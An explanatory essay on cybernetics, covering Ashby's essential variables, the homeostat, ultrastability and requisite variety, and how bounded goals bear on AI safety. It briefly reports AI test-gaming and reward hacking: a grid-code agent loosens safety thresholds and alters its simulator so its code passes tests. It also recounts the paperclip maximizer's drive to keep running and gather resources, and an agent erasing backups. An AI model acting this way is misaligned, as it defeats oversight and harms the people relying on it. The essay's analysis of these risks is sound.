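# Cybernetic regulation theory and AI systems that keep conditions within bounds

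## What does it mean for a machine to have a goal with limits?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It took shape in the 1940s, drawing on engineering, physiology and mathematics. Its central examples are systems that hold something steady, such as a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 °C or a human body that keeps its own temperature near 37 °C. These systems have goals in a sense precise enough for engineers to use in design. The goals have limits, because heating the room above 20 °C is as much an error as letting it fall below.

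Much of the theory of artificial intelligence starts with a machine whose goal is to make a score as large as possible. Some AI safety researchers worry about what a very capable machine might do to maximize that score, and they have proposed returning to an older kind of goal, which is to keep certain quantities within limits. Cybernetics is the oldest general theory of machines with such goals.

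The name "cybernetics" came from Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at MIT. His 1948 book *Cybernetics* described a new theory of control, feedback and communication in biological and electromechanical systems (MIT Libraries, 2011). Wiener recalls in the book that the people working on these problems had no common terminology, so in 1947 they coined a word from the Greek for steersman. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), an English psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, did most to turn the subject into a general theory. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) defines the field as the study of ways of behaving rather than things, and includes all possible machines, built or unbuilt. Ashby wanted a single vocabulary that would describe an automatic pilot and a reflex of the cerebellum as the same kind of mechanism. He hoped to learn what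 principles govern attempts to restore normal function to a sick organism as complex as a human patient.

### Feedback

In a house with a thermostat, the room is the *plant*, the thing being regulated. A cold wind is a *disturbance*, an outside influence that pushes the temperature away from where it should be. A sensor measures the temperature, and the *regulator* (here the thermostat and the furnace it switches) compares the reading with the *setpoint*, the single value at which the temperature should stay, and heats the room if the reading is too low. The heat changes the next reading, which the regulator uses to decide whether to keep heating. Using the measured result of past action to decide the next action is called *feedback*.

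James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine near a set speed without electricity. Two balls hang on rods from opposite sides of a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and rise, and a linkage closes the steam valves. When it slows, the balls fall and the linkage opens the valves. The weight of the balls and the length of the rods determine the setpoint, which isn't written down as a number anywhere.

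Whether a thermostat keeps the temperature steady depends on how each part affects the next. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) traces the links in a gas thermostat. The temperature changes the size of a capsule, the capsule moves a lever, the lever turns a tap, the tap alters the flow of gas, the flow alters the flame, and the flame alters the temperature. Each link either preserves or reverses the direction of a change, and the loop opposes a disturbance only if an odd number of links reverse the direction. Even after a designer has fixed five of the six links, the sixth determines whether the loop is stable. Connecting the parts at random would produce a stable thermostat about half the time, which is why Ashby insists that stability is a property of the whole loop rather than of any part.

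A regulator with one connection the wrong way round can increase an error instead of reducing it. Suppose a water bath is 4 degrees too warm and the regulator removes half the error each minute. The error falls from 4 degrees to 2, then 1, then 0.5, and keeps shrinking. If one link is reversed, the same machine adds half the error each minute, so the error grows from 4 degrees to 6, then 9, then 13.5. This is called runaway, or positive feedback. Ashby remarks that nobody can put a limit on the later temperature of such a thermostat without outside facts, such as the melting point of its solder.

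The right direction is not enough, though. If *e* is the error and *k* the fraction of it that the regulator cancels at each step, then

next *e* = (1 − *k*) × *e*,

and the error shrinks only while *k* lies between 0 and 2. At *k* = 2.5 the correction points the right way but overshoots, and the error runs 4, −6, 9, −13.5. Engineers call this hunting. Wiener describes a ship's steering engine that swings its rudder ever more wildly until it breaks down, and a patient with an injured cerebellum whose movements go wrong in the same way. Offered a cigarette, the patient swings a hand past it, then back past it, and then past it again; given a glass of water, he empties it in these swings before he can bring it to his mouth.

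The comparison between the patient and the steering engine came out of war work. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but set Wiener thinking about purpose. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then proposed in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that a thing behaves purposefully, in the sense that interested them, when the gap between its present state and a goal controls what it does. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way toward no final condition.

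This notion of purpose assumes little. Ashby was willing to say that even a pendulum "seeks the centre", since the force on it always points there. The notion is useful because it lets us describe a machine's goal without making any claim about a mind. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, a goal is a final condition that the behaving thing can reach. A score with no upper limit provides no such condition, so there is no error that could fall to zero.

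### Essential variables

The governor regulates one quantity. An animal has to regulate many, and some matter more than others. Ashby observes that cutting a man's hair from 4 inches to 1 is a trivial change, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 mm of mercury to 30, he will soon be dead. Blood pressure, unlike hair length, is an *essential variable*, a quantity that must stay within given limits for the system to count as surviving.

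Ashby wanted to distinguish essential variables from the rest by experiment, without assuming any medical knowledge. The experimenter would start members of a species from many different states and observe what happened to each. The animal returns to normal after a large change in some variables, but after a large change in others the deviations grow until the "machine" has become something very different from what it was. A large change in one important variable also changes the others. If a rat's pulse is zero, its breathing will soon stop, its temperature will fall to that of the room, and bacteria will multiply in its tissues. Ashby conceded that there is no sharp line between essential variables and the rest, and asked only for a rough order of importance.

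The definition of survival follows. The state of the animal traces a path over time, which Ashby calls a line of behaviour, and the animal survives when that path "takes no essential variable outside given limits". With essential variables *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and limits *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ for each, the condition is

*a*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every variable *i* and every time *t*.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to present-day AI agents, puts the same idea more compactly by requiring the state *x*(*t*) to remain in a "viability region" Ω at all times. Perfect blood pressure therefore does not make up for a fatal temperature, nor does a good average over the year make up for one afternoon outside Ω. All states inside Ω are equally good.

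Ashby calls behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. His best example is glucose in the blood, which should not fall below about 0.06 per cent or rise above about 0.18 per cent. At about 0.07 per cent, just before the danger point, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline and the liver turns its stores into glucose. Low glucose also increases appetite. If the level rises too far, the pancreas secretes more insulin, and the liver, muscles and skin take glucose out of the blood. Above 0.18 per cent, the kidneys excrete it.

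Ashby then stretched the definition to cover a cat that settles at a comfortable distance from the fire, and car brakes, which keep the stress on passengers' bones within bounds. He saw a difficulty himself, and asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. Rather than fully answer, he restricted the claim to simpler creatures and some human activities. This leaves open how much of what people care about can be expressed as a list of limits.

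One more of his points matters for AI. Constancy in the essential variables does not mean a quiet machine. A good thermostat reacts vigorously to a small change, and it is this activity that keeps the temperature still. A thirsty fish need only swallow, whereas a thirsty antelope must search, travel and find a safe way down to the river. The limits on water in the blood put no limit on the journey. (Ashby's most original step, a machine that changes its own way of behaving when an essential variable nears its limit, builds on this definition.)

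### Setpoint, target range and maximum

A graph can show each kind of goal, with the quantity along the bottom and a score up the side. For a setpoint, the curve has a single peak and falls away on both sides. For a *target range*, an interval in which any value is equally acceptable, the curve has a flat top and drops at each edge. For a quantity to be maximized, the curve keeps rising to the right.

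For example, a machine might control a patient's blood glucose, for which Ashby's limits come to 60 and 180 milligrams per 100 millilitres. The setpoint score is minus the square of the reading's distance from 100. The range score is zero inside the limits and, outside them, minus the distance to the nearer limit. The third score is the reading itself.

| Glucose reading | Score for a setpoint of 100 | Score for a range of 60 to 180 | Score for "as much as possible" |
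|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2,500 | −10 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 150 | −2,500 | 0 | 150 |
| 400 | −90,000 | −220 | 400 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The setpoint column ranks 50 and 150 as equally bad, although 50 is dangerous and 150 is fine, because a symmetrical penalty around a setpoint does not show where the real limits are. The range column correctly ranks 150 above 50, but it ranks 100 and 150 equally, so something else must determine which of the two the machine aims for. In the last column, 400 ranks highest, and 500 would rank higher still.

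The standard way to choose between actions with uncertain results is by *expected utility*. The machine multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose one dose leaves the reading at 150 for certain, and another leaves it at 60 or 400 with equal chances. The gamble has the higher total if the goal is "as much as possible" (230 against 150), but the safe dose has the higher total under the range score (0 against −110).

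An agent that chooses in this way is a *maximizer*, whichever of the three curves it uses. For example, a machine that picks the action with the highest expected score on the flat-topped curve is a maximizer, even though its score can't rise above zero. *Maximizer* describes how a machine chooses, while *setpoint-seeking system* describes its goal, whatever method it uses to pursue that goal.

In *reinforcement learning*, a common way to train AI systems, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical *reward* based on the results. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, so that the total reward over time tends to rise. People often describe the trained agent as having the goal of maximizing expected total reward, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats that description as an assumption, which it calls the Objective Satisfaction Assumption.

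### Why AI safety took up the idea

Since its beginning, the field of AI has built systems that optimize a fixed, known objective, an approach Russell (2022) calls a standard model in *If We Succeed*. Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that when the objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

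Suppose a machine runs a factory and is scored only on the factory's output. Each extra unit of electricity raises output a little, and the factory and a nearby town draw on the same 100 units. The plan with the best score takes all 100, even though the last unit may add almost nothing, because the score doesn't count the town's supply. The machine can therefore take the town's electricity without anyone having designed it to harm the town.

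The standard example comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), in which an extremely capable machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. In the version in *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), it might start by collecting paperclips or earning money to buy them, then work on increasing its own intelligence so that it can get more. Eventually it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with nearly any goal of this sort. An agent pursues such *instrumental goals* only as a means to something else, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that they are the main danger because they bring the agent into conflict with humans.

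Some critics find the story silly because a machine that reads its instructions so stupidly is hardly a superintelligence. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reports this objection with some sympathy but adds that the underlying problem is real, since reinforcement learning agents do find loopholes that raise their reward without achieving the intended goal. This is called reward hacking. Its counterpart in human affairs is *Goodhart's law*: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Schools judged by test scores teach to the test, and scientists judged by publication counts split one good paper into several thin ones.

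In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that when an agent maximizes a proxy for its designer's true preferences over outcomes, the proxy must carry a minimum amount of information about those preferences for the result to stay above a safety threshold. That minimum grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about, because the proxy must then also rank many fallback outcomes correctly. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, they estimate that the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes. If the proxy carries less than the minimum, a sufficiently capable maximizer does worse than a policy chosen in complete ignorance. Their example is an agent that runs the code for an electricity grid and has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds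 that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

The proof rests on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, however similar. A second theorem assumes the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Whether the requirement stays enormous then depends on how hard it is to reach any given group. So the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the danger. Marklund and colleagues also prove that if one limits how hard the agent optimizes, even a crude proxy can leave the designer better off than having no agent.

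A goal with limits seems to build that restraint into the objective. If 100 paperclips are enough, making another million adds nothing to the score. Heylighen takes the idea directly from Ashby, who saw achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. Heylighen also argues that nobody could write down a complete utility function for the real world, because the interactions among variables are too many to compute. But a designer who cannot list everything that belongs in a utility function will also struggle to list everything that needs a limit.

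The proposal is appealing because a ceiling on the score should remove the drive to extremes, but it is not obvious that it does. Russell's warning is easy to believe when a system pushes some variable as high or as low as it will go. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that things might be different if the variables need only take certain plausible values. However, the theorem of Marklund and colleagues makes no exception for ceilings. It requires the proxy to have a highest-ranked outcome and allows ties, and a score that is flat inside a target range and drops in steps outside it satisfies both conditions.

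## How does an ultrastable machine adapt, and why did the method not scale?

A thermostat with one link reversed keeps driving the room away from its setpoint until a part melts or somebody rewires it. Ashby wanted a machine that would correct the link by itself. He took the problem from animals. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it, dab at it with a paw, or crouch and stalk it. Later it sits close enough to stay warm without getting burned. Connections in its brain have changed, but a single nerve cell has no contact with the fire, so nothing about the cell itself could mark one change as better than another. Ashby wanted to explain why the changes still usually add up to an improvement.

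Ashby's answer was that the changes can be random, provided they stop at the right moment.

### Two loops

What Ashby calls an *ultrastable* machine has two feedback loops. The fast loop is an ordinary one, like the loop between a thermostat and a room. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that set the direction and strength of each link. The slow loop runs from the essential variables to those parameters and stays idle while the essential variables are well inside their limits. When one of them comes near a limit, the machine has reached what Ashby calls a *critical state*, and the slow loop replaces the parameters with new ones drawn at random. If those also lead to a critical state, it draws again. The machine keeps the first set that avoids critical states, because nothing triggers another draw.

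In symbols, write *x* for the quantities that vary continuously and *a* for the parameters. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*; *a*) while *x* is inside the critical boundary, and

*a* → new random values whenever *x* reaches the boundary.

The second rule takes no account of how bad the old values were, or of the direction in which better ones might lie.

Ashby explained the process using "fields", maps that show where the system will go from every possible state under one set of parameters. With two variables the map is flat, and the critical states form a boundary around the safe region. In his example, the system starts at point X in field I and follows a path to the boundary at Y. The parameters jump, producing field II, but the path from Y again leads outward and meets the boundary at Z. Another jump produces field III, which contains a stable resting point. A system that started close to that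 point would have settled there, but the path from Z leads out of the region, so the parameters jump again. In field IV the path from Z runs inward to a resting point, where the system stops and the search ends.

The fate of field III shows that the machine tests only the path it happens to be on. It can therefore discard a serviceable field because of an unlucky starting point, or keep a poor one in which few other paths are safe. Ashby knew this and relied on small random disturbances to weed out the poor fields. A disturbance moves the system onto a neighbouring path, and if that path reaches the edge of the safe region, the machine discards the field. The fields that last tend to have their resting points near the middle of the region.

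Ashby went further in the 1960 edition of his book, claiming that every isolated system whose present state determines its next state moves toward equilibrium. A notebook page on his work, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, lists this among his overstatements, since some chaotic systems without friction wander over nearly all their possible states and never settle. The ultrastable machine doesn't depend on this general claim; it needs only that some available setting keeps the system within bounds and that its random draws reach that setting in time.

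Ashby took a living example from the biologist H. S. Jennings, who ran a stream of carmine grains over *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached in a tube. The animal first bends to one side. If the grains keep coming, it briefly reverses the beat of its cilia, then contracts into the tube, and finally breaks its attachment and swims away to build a tube elsewhere. Like an ultrastable system, it keeps changing its behavior for as long as the irritation lasts. But the match is looser than Ashby suggests. An ultrastable system picks each change at random, while *Stentor* usually tries its reactions in the same order, with mild ones before those that interrupt its feeding or make it abandon its tube.

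### The homeostat

To test the reasoning Ashby built a machine to the definition and called it the homeostat. It has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the angle of each magnet from its central position is the quantity to keep within limits. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at either end. The position of the wire in the trough sets a voltage, and from this the unit produces a current roughly proportional to the magnet's angle. Every unit sends its current to the other three, and can also send it back to itself, through coils that push the receiving magnet. If *x*ᵢ is the angle of magnet *i*, then with suitable units of time

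d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + *a*ᵢ₃*x*₃ + *a*ᵢ₄*x*₄,

where each *a*, a number between −1 and 1, gives the direction and strength of one unit's push on another. With some sets of numbers the magnets return to the centre after a push and actively resist displacement. With other sets they run away.

A stepping switch in each unit sets these numbers. When the unit's magnet swings out to about 45 degrees, a relay closes and the switch moves to the next of its 25 positions. Ashby took the values at each position from a published table of random numbers, so he could not favour good ones. Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

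Ashby's simplest experiment used one unit connected to itself. When he reversed the connection by hand, the magnet swung away from its central position, and the first new switch position happened to be stable. He reversed the connection again, and this time three positions failed before the fourth held. With two units, he reversed the link from unit 1 to unit 2, and the switch eventually settled on a position that reversed the link from unit 2 to unit 1. As in the thermostat, stability depended on an odd number of reversing links. Ashby's change had made the number even, and the random search continued until it was odd again.

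A harder test added a complication that nobody had thought of when the machine was built. While three units were running stably, Ashby joined two of their magnets with a light glass fibre, which forced them to move together. The system became unstable, and its switches moved until they reached settings that made it stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more. The equations show how this can happen. If we ignore the third unit, the joined magnets act as one, and the pair is stable if the sum *a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂ + *a*₂₁ + *a*₂₂ is negative. If each magnet pushes itself outward with strength 0.5 and pushes its neighbour the opposite way with strength 0.6, the sum is −0.2, so the joined pair returns to the centre. Without the fibre, any difference between their angles grows at a rate of 1.1, and the magnets swing apart. The homeostat had adapted to the fibre, and its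 new stability depended on it.

In another run Ashby reversed one connection from time to time, so the machine alternated between two environments. A setting that suits only one is lost at the next reversal. The second switch position he recorded happened to suit both, and the reversals caused no switching after that. He compared this with a cat that has to catch both mice, which run for corners, and birds, which fly up.

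These results persuaded Ashby that ultrastability could spare designers much work. A designer must correctly adjust at least a thousand parameters to make an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable. By his count, the designer of an ultrastable one needs to specify only about six things. He thought an ultrastable autopilot could safely be connected to an aircraft's ailerons at random.

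The principle also works in a machine with a task of its own. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, describes robots that steer toward a light. Artificial evolution had selected them for approaching the light with normal sensors and for keeping the activity of their artificial neurons steady. When a neuron's activity goes too high or too low, its connections start to change. Di Paolo swapped the left and right sensors, a change no robot had encountered during its evolution. The neurons left their normal range, the connections changed, and eventually the robot approached the light again. The essential variables here are the neurons' activity levels, which don't measure whether the robot is approaching the light, so the recovery relied on the link that evolution had created between steady neurons and successful steering. Di Paolo adds that few ultrastable robots exist.

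### Waiting for everything at once

Ashby devoted a chapter of *Design for a Brain* to what the homeostat could not do. The homeostat shows no partial success. In the run with three failures, it had no success after the third trial and complete success after the fourth, whereas a puppy grows steadier on its legs day by day. It also loses its adaptation to environment A when it adapts to B, so it has to start from scratch on returning to A, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two.

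The method also depends on the delay between trials. A good setting needs time to move the system away from the limit, so a switch that moves again too soon discards a setting that would have worked. Waiting too long gives a bad setting time to do damage. Ashby fitted the homeostat with a device that let the switches move only about every two or three seconds. He chose this interval himself, rather than leaving it to the random search, and it had to suit the speed of the magnets.

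Ashby defended several of the failures by arguing that animals fail in the same situations, since he wanted to copy the brain, faults included. That defence is valid for a theory of the brain but not for engineering, and even Ashby couldn't use it to excuse slowness, the worst failure.

Let *p* be the probability that a random setting is stable, and *m* the average number of trials needed to find a stable one. The machine makes at least one trial, which fails with probability 1 − *p* and leaves it where it started, so *m* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/*p*. If one setting must be stable in all *N* environments, and its stability in each is independent of the others, the probability falls to *p*ᴺ and the average number of trials rises to 1/*p*ᴺ.

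Ashby took *p* to be one in ten and assumed that the machine finds a setting for a single environment in one second on average. Two environments then take 10 seconds and three take 100. Twenty take 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 320 billion years, which is more than twenty times the age of the universe. A machine a billion times faster would still need about 300 years. These times are so long because the environments are assumed to be independent. Environments with much in common would need fewer trials, but a general method of adaptation must also work when they have little in common.

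Adding variables has the same effect as adding environments. Half of all settings are stable with one variable, as with the randomly connected thermostat, and a quarter are stable with two. Ashby tested larger random systems by hand, using coefficients from the same random number table, and found the work very slow beyond three variables. He admitted that the results proved little, but advised readers to assume that a large system joined at random is unstable until someone shows otherwise. A homeostat with as many units as the brain has nerve cells would in practice never settle.

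A few switches already supply more settings than anyone could use, so adding more would not help. Thirty-five two-position switches could provide a new field ten times a second for seventy years. The method did not scale because it required all the parts to become stable at the same time. Ashby showed this by comparing three ways in which *N* parts might become stable, where each part has a probability *p* of doing so in any second.

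| How the parts become stable | Average wait | With 1,000 parts and *p* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/*p*ᴺ seconds | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, each staying stable | *N*/*p* seconds | 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes |
| Side by side, each staying stable | About 1/*p* seconds, growing slowly with *N* | About 11 seconds |

When the parts take turns, each waits 1/*p* seconds on average and the waits add up. When they work side by side, half the remaining parts settle each second, so the thousand become five hundred, then two hundred and fifty, and after about ten seconds one or none is left. (Ashby's own figures for these two cases, 8 minutes and half a second, are too low because he multiplied by *p* where his formulas divide by it.) Similarly, someone would have to watch ten billion cars, on average, to see ten in a row whose number plates end in 0, 1,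 2 and so on up to 9, but only about a hundred to see those digits in order with other cars allowed in between.

### Loosely joined parts

So Ashby kept the random search but dropped the requirement that every part affect every other. The extreme case is a creature made of wholly separate ultrastable systems, and the sea anemone comes close. If an experimenter feeds one side of its mouth meat and filter paper soaked in meat juice, that side accepts both for eight or ten trials and then rejects the paper. The other side keeps accepting paper until it has had the same training. An animal built like this can be partly adapted, keeps old adaptations while it finds new ones, and adapts quickly, but it cannot coordinate its parts.

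Ashby therefore proposed a *multistable* system, which consists of many ultrastable subsystems with temporary connections between them. The connections are temporary because many of the variables stay constant for long stretches. A constant variable passes on no influence, so two subsystems connected only through constant variables cannot affect each other while those variables stay constant. From this he derived that, to learn without forgetting, a system must have constant variables separating everything active in the old reaction from every parameter that the new learning changes.

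Such a system doesn't need to be steered toward the quick way of adapting. Suppose eight variables fall into two independent groups of four, and each variable has an even chance of being stable at any trial. The chance that a given group is stable at any trial is 1 in 16, and the chance that all eight variables are stable at once is 1 in 256. A group that becomes stable keeps its settings, so the system will nearly always reach stability one group at a time. Ashby compared this with a chemical reaction that could in principle happen when thirteen molecules collide at once, but in practice happens through a series of steps that each need only two or three molecules to collide.

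The argument works only if the world is also made up of largely independent parts, and Ashby thought that much of it is. He drew on Jennings's account of an hour in the life of *Paramecium*, another single-celled pond animal, and noted that the surface film, the juice of a crushed stem and a patch of carbon dioxide each affect it in one place and have no effect elsewhere. A learner driver can practise steering on an empty road without thinking about the gears, and changing gear on a bench without steering. The two tasks interact only at certain moments, such as on a sharp corner.

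A learner can adapt to some environments only by mastering their parts in the right order. The chimpanzees that Wolfe and Cowles taught, for example, learned to open boxes for tokens only after they had thoroughly learned to exchange tokens for fruit. Ashby conceded that he had no rigorous proof that a multistable system would succeed in an environment whose parts interact richly. He set aside extremely complex environments with no usable divisions, because he considered adaptation to them impossible given what was known at the time.

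Ashby offered a comparison with natural selection rather than a proof. Evolution coordinated the reflexes of the spinal cord through random changes and the removal of failures, and an ultrastable brain adapts in the same way. An adult who can cap a fountain pen without damaging the nib has had years of similar trials with buttonholes, keys, corks and needles. But natural selection works on whole populations and removes a failure by killing the animal, whereas a single brain or machine has to survive all its failed trials.

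Ashby also faced the objection that each new round of random trials would disturb the settings that older habits depend on. He agreed and pointed out that human memory has the same defect. In an experiment by Müller and Pilzecker, people who rested for half an hour after a lesson recalled 56 per cent of it, while those who spent the half hour learning something else recalled 26 per cent. This is fair evidence that brains share the defect, but it does not explain how they learn so much despite it.

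Within a few years, Ashby himself found the gap. In *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1956), he concluded that a machine which corrects many reactions by undirected switching will drift to a fixed percentage of correct ones and stay there. The more reactions are already right, the more likely it is that repairing a wrong one will upset a right one. Suppose each repair resets one faulty link and ten others picked at random, and a reset link comes out right one time in ten. Gains and losses then balance when only 11 per cent of the links are right, and a machine that does better for a while falls back to that level. Ashby wrote that to accumulate adaptations, a machine must send the corrective signal fairly accurately to the mechanisms responsible for the error. This requires a channel that carries information about which mechanisms those are. He noted that others, including Marvin Minsky,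 were already building machines with this kind of feedback.

Modern neural networks get that information from the *gradient*, a list that gives, for every parameter, how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Suppose a machine has *N* parameters *a*ᵢ with best values *b*ᵢ, and its error is

*E* = (*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + … + (*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ)².

The slope of the error for parameter *i* is 2(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ). If the machine moves every parameter against its slope by a quarter of that amount, it halves each parameter's distance from its best value. After ten such steps every parameter is about a thousand times closer, whether there are three parameters or three million. Random switching succeeds only when all the parameters land close enough to their best values at the same time, so the expected number of tries is again 1/*p*ᴺ. The homeostat's relay detects only that a magnet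 has reached 45 degrees, whereas a gradient gives a direction and a size for each parameter, so the machine can improve them all long before any is fully right.

Real errors are seldom such simple sums, and gradients need an error that changes smoothly with the parameters, which a stepping switch cannot provide because it jumps between fixed positions. A network trained by gradients on a new task also tends to lose what it learned on the previous one. To address that problem, some researchers have returned to separating the two loops. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes the homeostat as a machine with two clocks, a fast one that adapts within a configuration and a slow one that changes the configuration only on failure. It builds a memory that works the same way and also merges parts that have become redundant. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* recommends two-level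 feedback for present-day AI agents. In such an agent, the slow loop need not choose at random, because a record of what went wrong can guide the next attempt.

### Breaches that cannot be undone

Even a much better search would not remove one of the failures Ashby listed. He imagined a homeostat connected to a relay that normally does nothing. If the magnets pass through one particular state, the relay releases a powerful spring that drags them away from the centre. The neighbouring states contain no sign of the danger, and no magnet is near its limit, so the slow loop is idle. The homeostat will therefore enter the fatal state as readily as any other. Ashby called such features of an environment "lethal" discontinuities, and observed that hunters have always exploited them. A stalking cat keeps the landscape looking peaceful until the last moment, and a person poisoning vermin must make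 sure that the first dose kills.

Di Paolo raises a related difficulty with the whole scheme. If a variable is truly essential, the animal should die when it goes out of bounds, and if the animal survives, it is unclear in what sense the variable was essential. Ashby would reply that the critical states must lie inside the lethal limits, so that the search starts while the animal is still alive. Entering a critical state then serves as a warning, and the machine has only as many trials as it can fit in before the variable reaches the lethal limit.

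If the machine has time for *k* trials between warning and limit, each with probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is one in ten and there is time for ten trials, the machine survives about 65 per cent of the time. If ten parts must all be right at once, and each has an even chance, *p* is 1/1,024 and the machine survives ten trials about 1 per cent of the time. The spring leaves no interval between warning and limit, so *k* is zero and the machine is lost whatever the value of *p*.

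The same holds for an AI system that changes its behaviour only after something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent runs a company's servers and revises its methods whenever response times cross a threshold. It can recover from slow servers, because slowness does no permanent harm and the next method may be better. But if one of its methods erases the only backup, revising the method afterwards won't restore the data. A gradient is no better than a stepping switch here if the erasure is the first sign of error.

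Learning theory has made the point exact. As Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out, most algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and in essence they try all possible behaviours. Their alternative scores an agent on its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round *t*, given that none has happened yet, the score is the product

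μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The chance of staying safe over many rounds is the product of the chances for each round, so an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor questions, and prove that in general an algorithm must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

If the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, there is an algorithm whose shortfall against the mentor and rate of asking for help both approach zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains the basic idea. The agent acts by itself in states close to ones it has already asked about, and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. It has to ask because it never observes the probability of catastrophe,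 only whether one has occurred, and by then it is too late to use the observation. The mentor supplies knowledge of a breach that the machine has not yet suffered, which neither of Ashby's loops can do. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent whose mentor doesn't know about the spring may still set it off.

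## How many different responses does a regulator need?

A mentor can point a machine to the right response only if the machine can produce it. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby worked out how many different responses a regulator needs and called the result the *law of requisite variety*. *Variety* here means the number of distinct possibilities in a set. Several recent papers cite the law as a limit on what AI agents can do and on how well people can oversee them.

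### A game played on a table

Ashby set the problem up as a game between D, the source of disturbances, and R, the regulator. D picks a row of a table. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where the two meet is the outcome. The table stands for the part of the world that R has to take as given. One of Ashby's tables has five disturbances, four responses and three possible outcomes, *a*, *b* and *d*. Here it is with a dash in place of every *b* and *d*:

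| Disturbance | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | a | a |
| 2 | a | – | a | – |
| 3 | – | a | a | a |
| 4 | – | – | a | – |
| 5 | – | a | – | – |

R can always get *a* by using response γ against the first four disturbances and β against the fifth. Two responses are enough for five disturbances because column γ contains *a* four times.

Ashby excluded such easy tables by applying his law only to tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so R can repeat an outcome only by changing its response. With *c* columns, an outcome appears at most *c* times, so it can cover at most *c* of the *r* rows. However well R plays, at least *r*/*c* different outcomes will occur.

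Suppose sunshine and visitors can warm an 18 °C room by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 8. The regulator has two responses. It can leave a cooler off, or switch it on to lower the temperature by 4 degrees.

| Warming | Final temperature, cooler off | Final temperature, cooler on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 21 | 17 |
| 4 | 22 | 18 |
| 5 | 23 | 19 |
| 6 | 24 | 20 |
| 7 | 25 | 21 |
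| 8 | 26 | 22 |

Neither column repeats a temperature, so eight disturbances and two responses leave at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes. The regulator reaches this minimum by switching the cooler on only when the warming is 5 degrees or more. This keeps the room within a target range of 19 to 22, but holding a setpoint of 20 would take eight responses, one for each amount of warming.

A regulator cannot always achieve the minimum. If the cooler lowered the temperature by 10 degrees, the two columns would have no temperature in common, and the eight disturbances would still produce eight different outcomes.

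### Bits, shells and noise

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

Measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2, the cooler example has 3 bits of disturbance, 1 bit of response and 2 bits of outcome. Ashby wrote of a regulator R and disturbances D that "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D".

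That phrase needs a qualification, which Ashby supplied. A tortoise's shell reduces many different blows and bites to the same negligible effect, without any information about which is coming. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust. Passive protection like the shell's appears in the table as repeated outcomes. If each outcome appears *k* times in its column, the law becomes

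V_O ≥ V_D − log *k* − V_R.

Suppose the room had thick walls, so that warmings of 1 and 2 degrees had the same effect, as did 3 and 4, and so on. Then *k* would be 2, and the minimum would fall from four outcomes to two.

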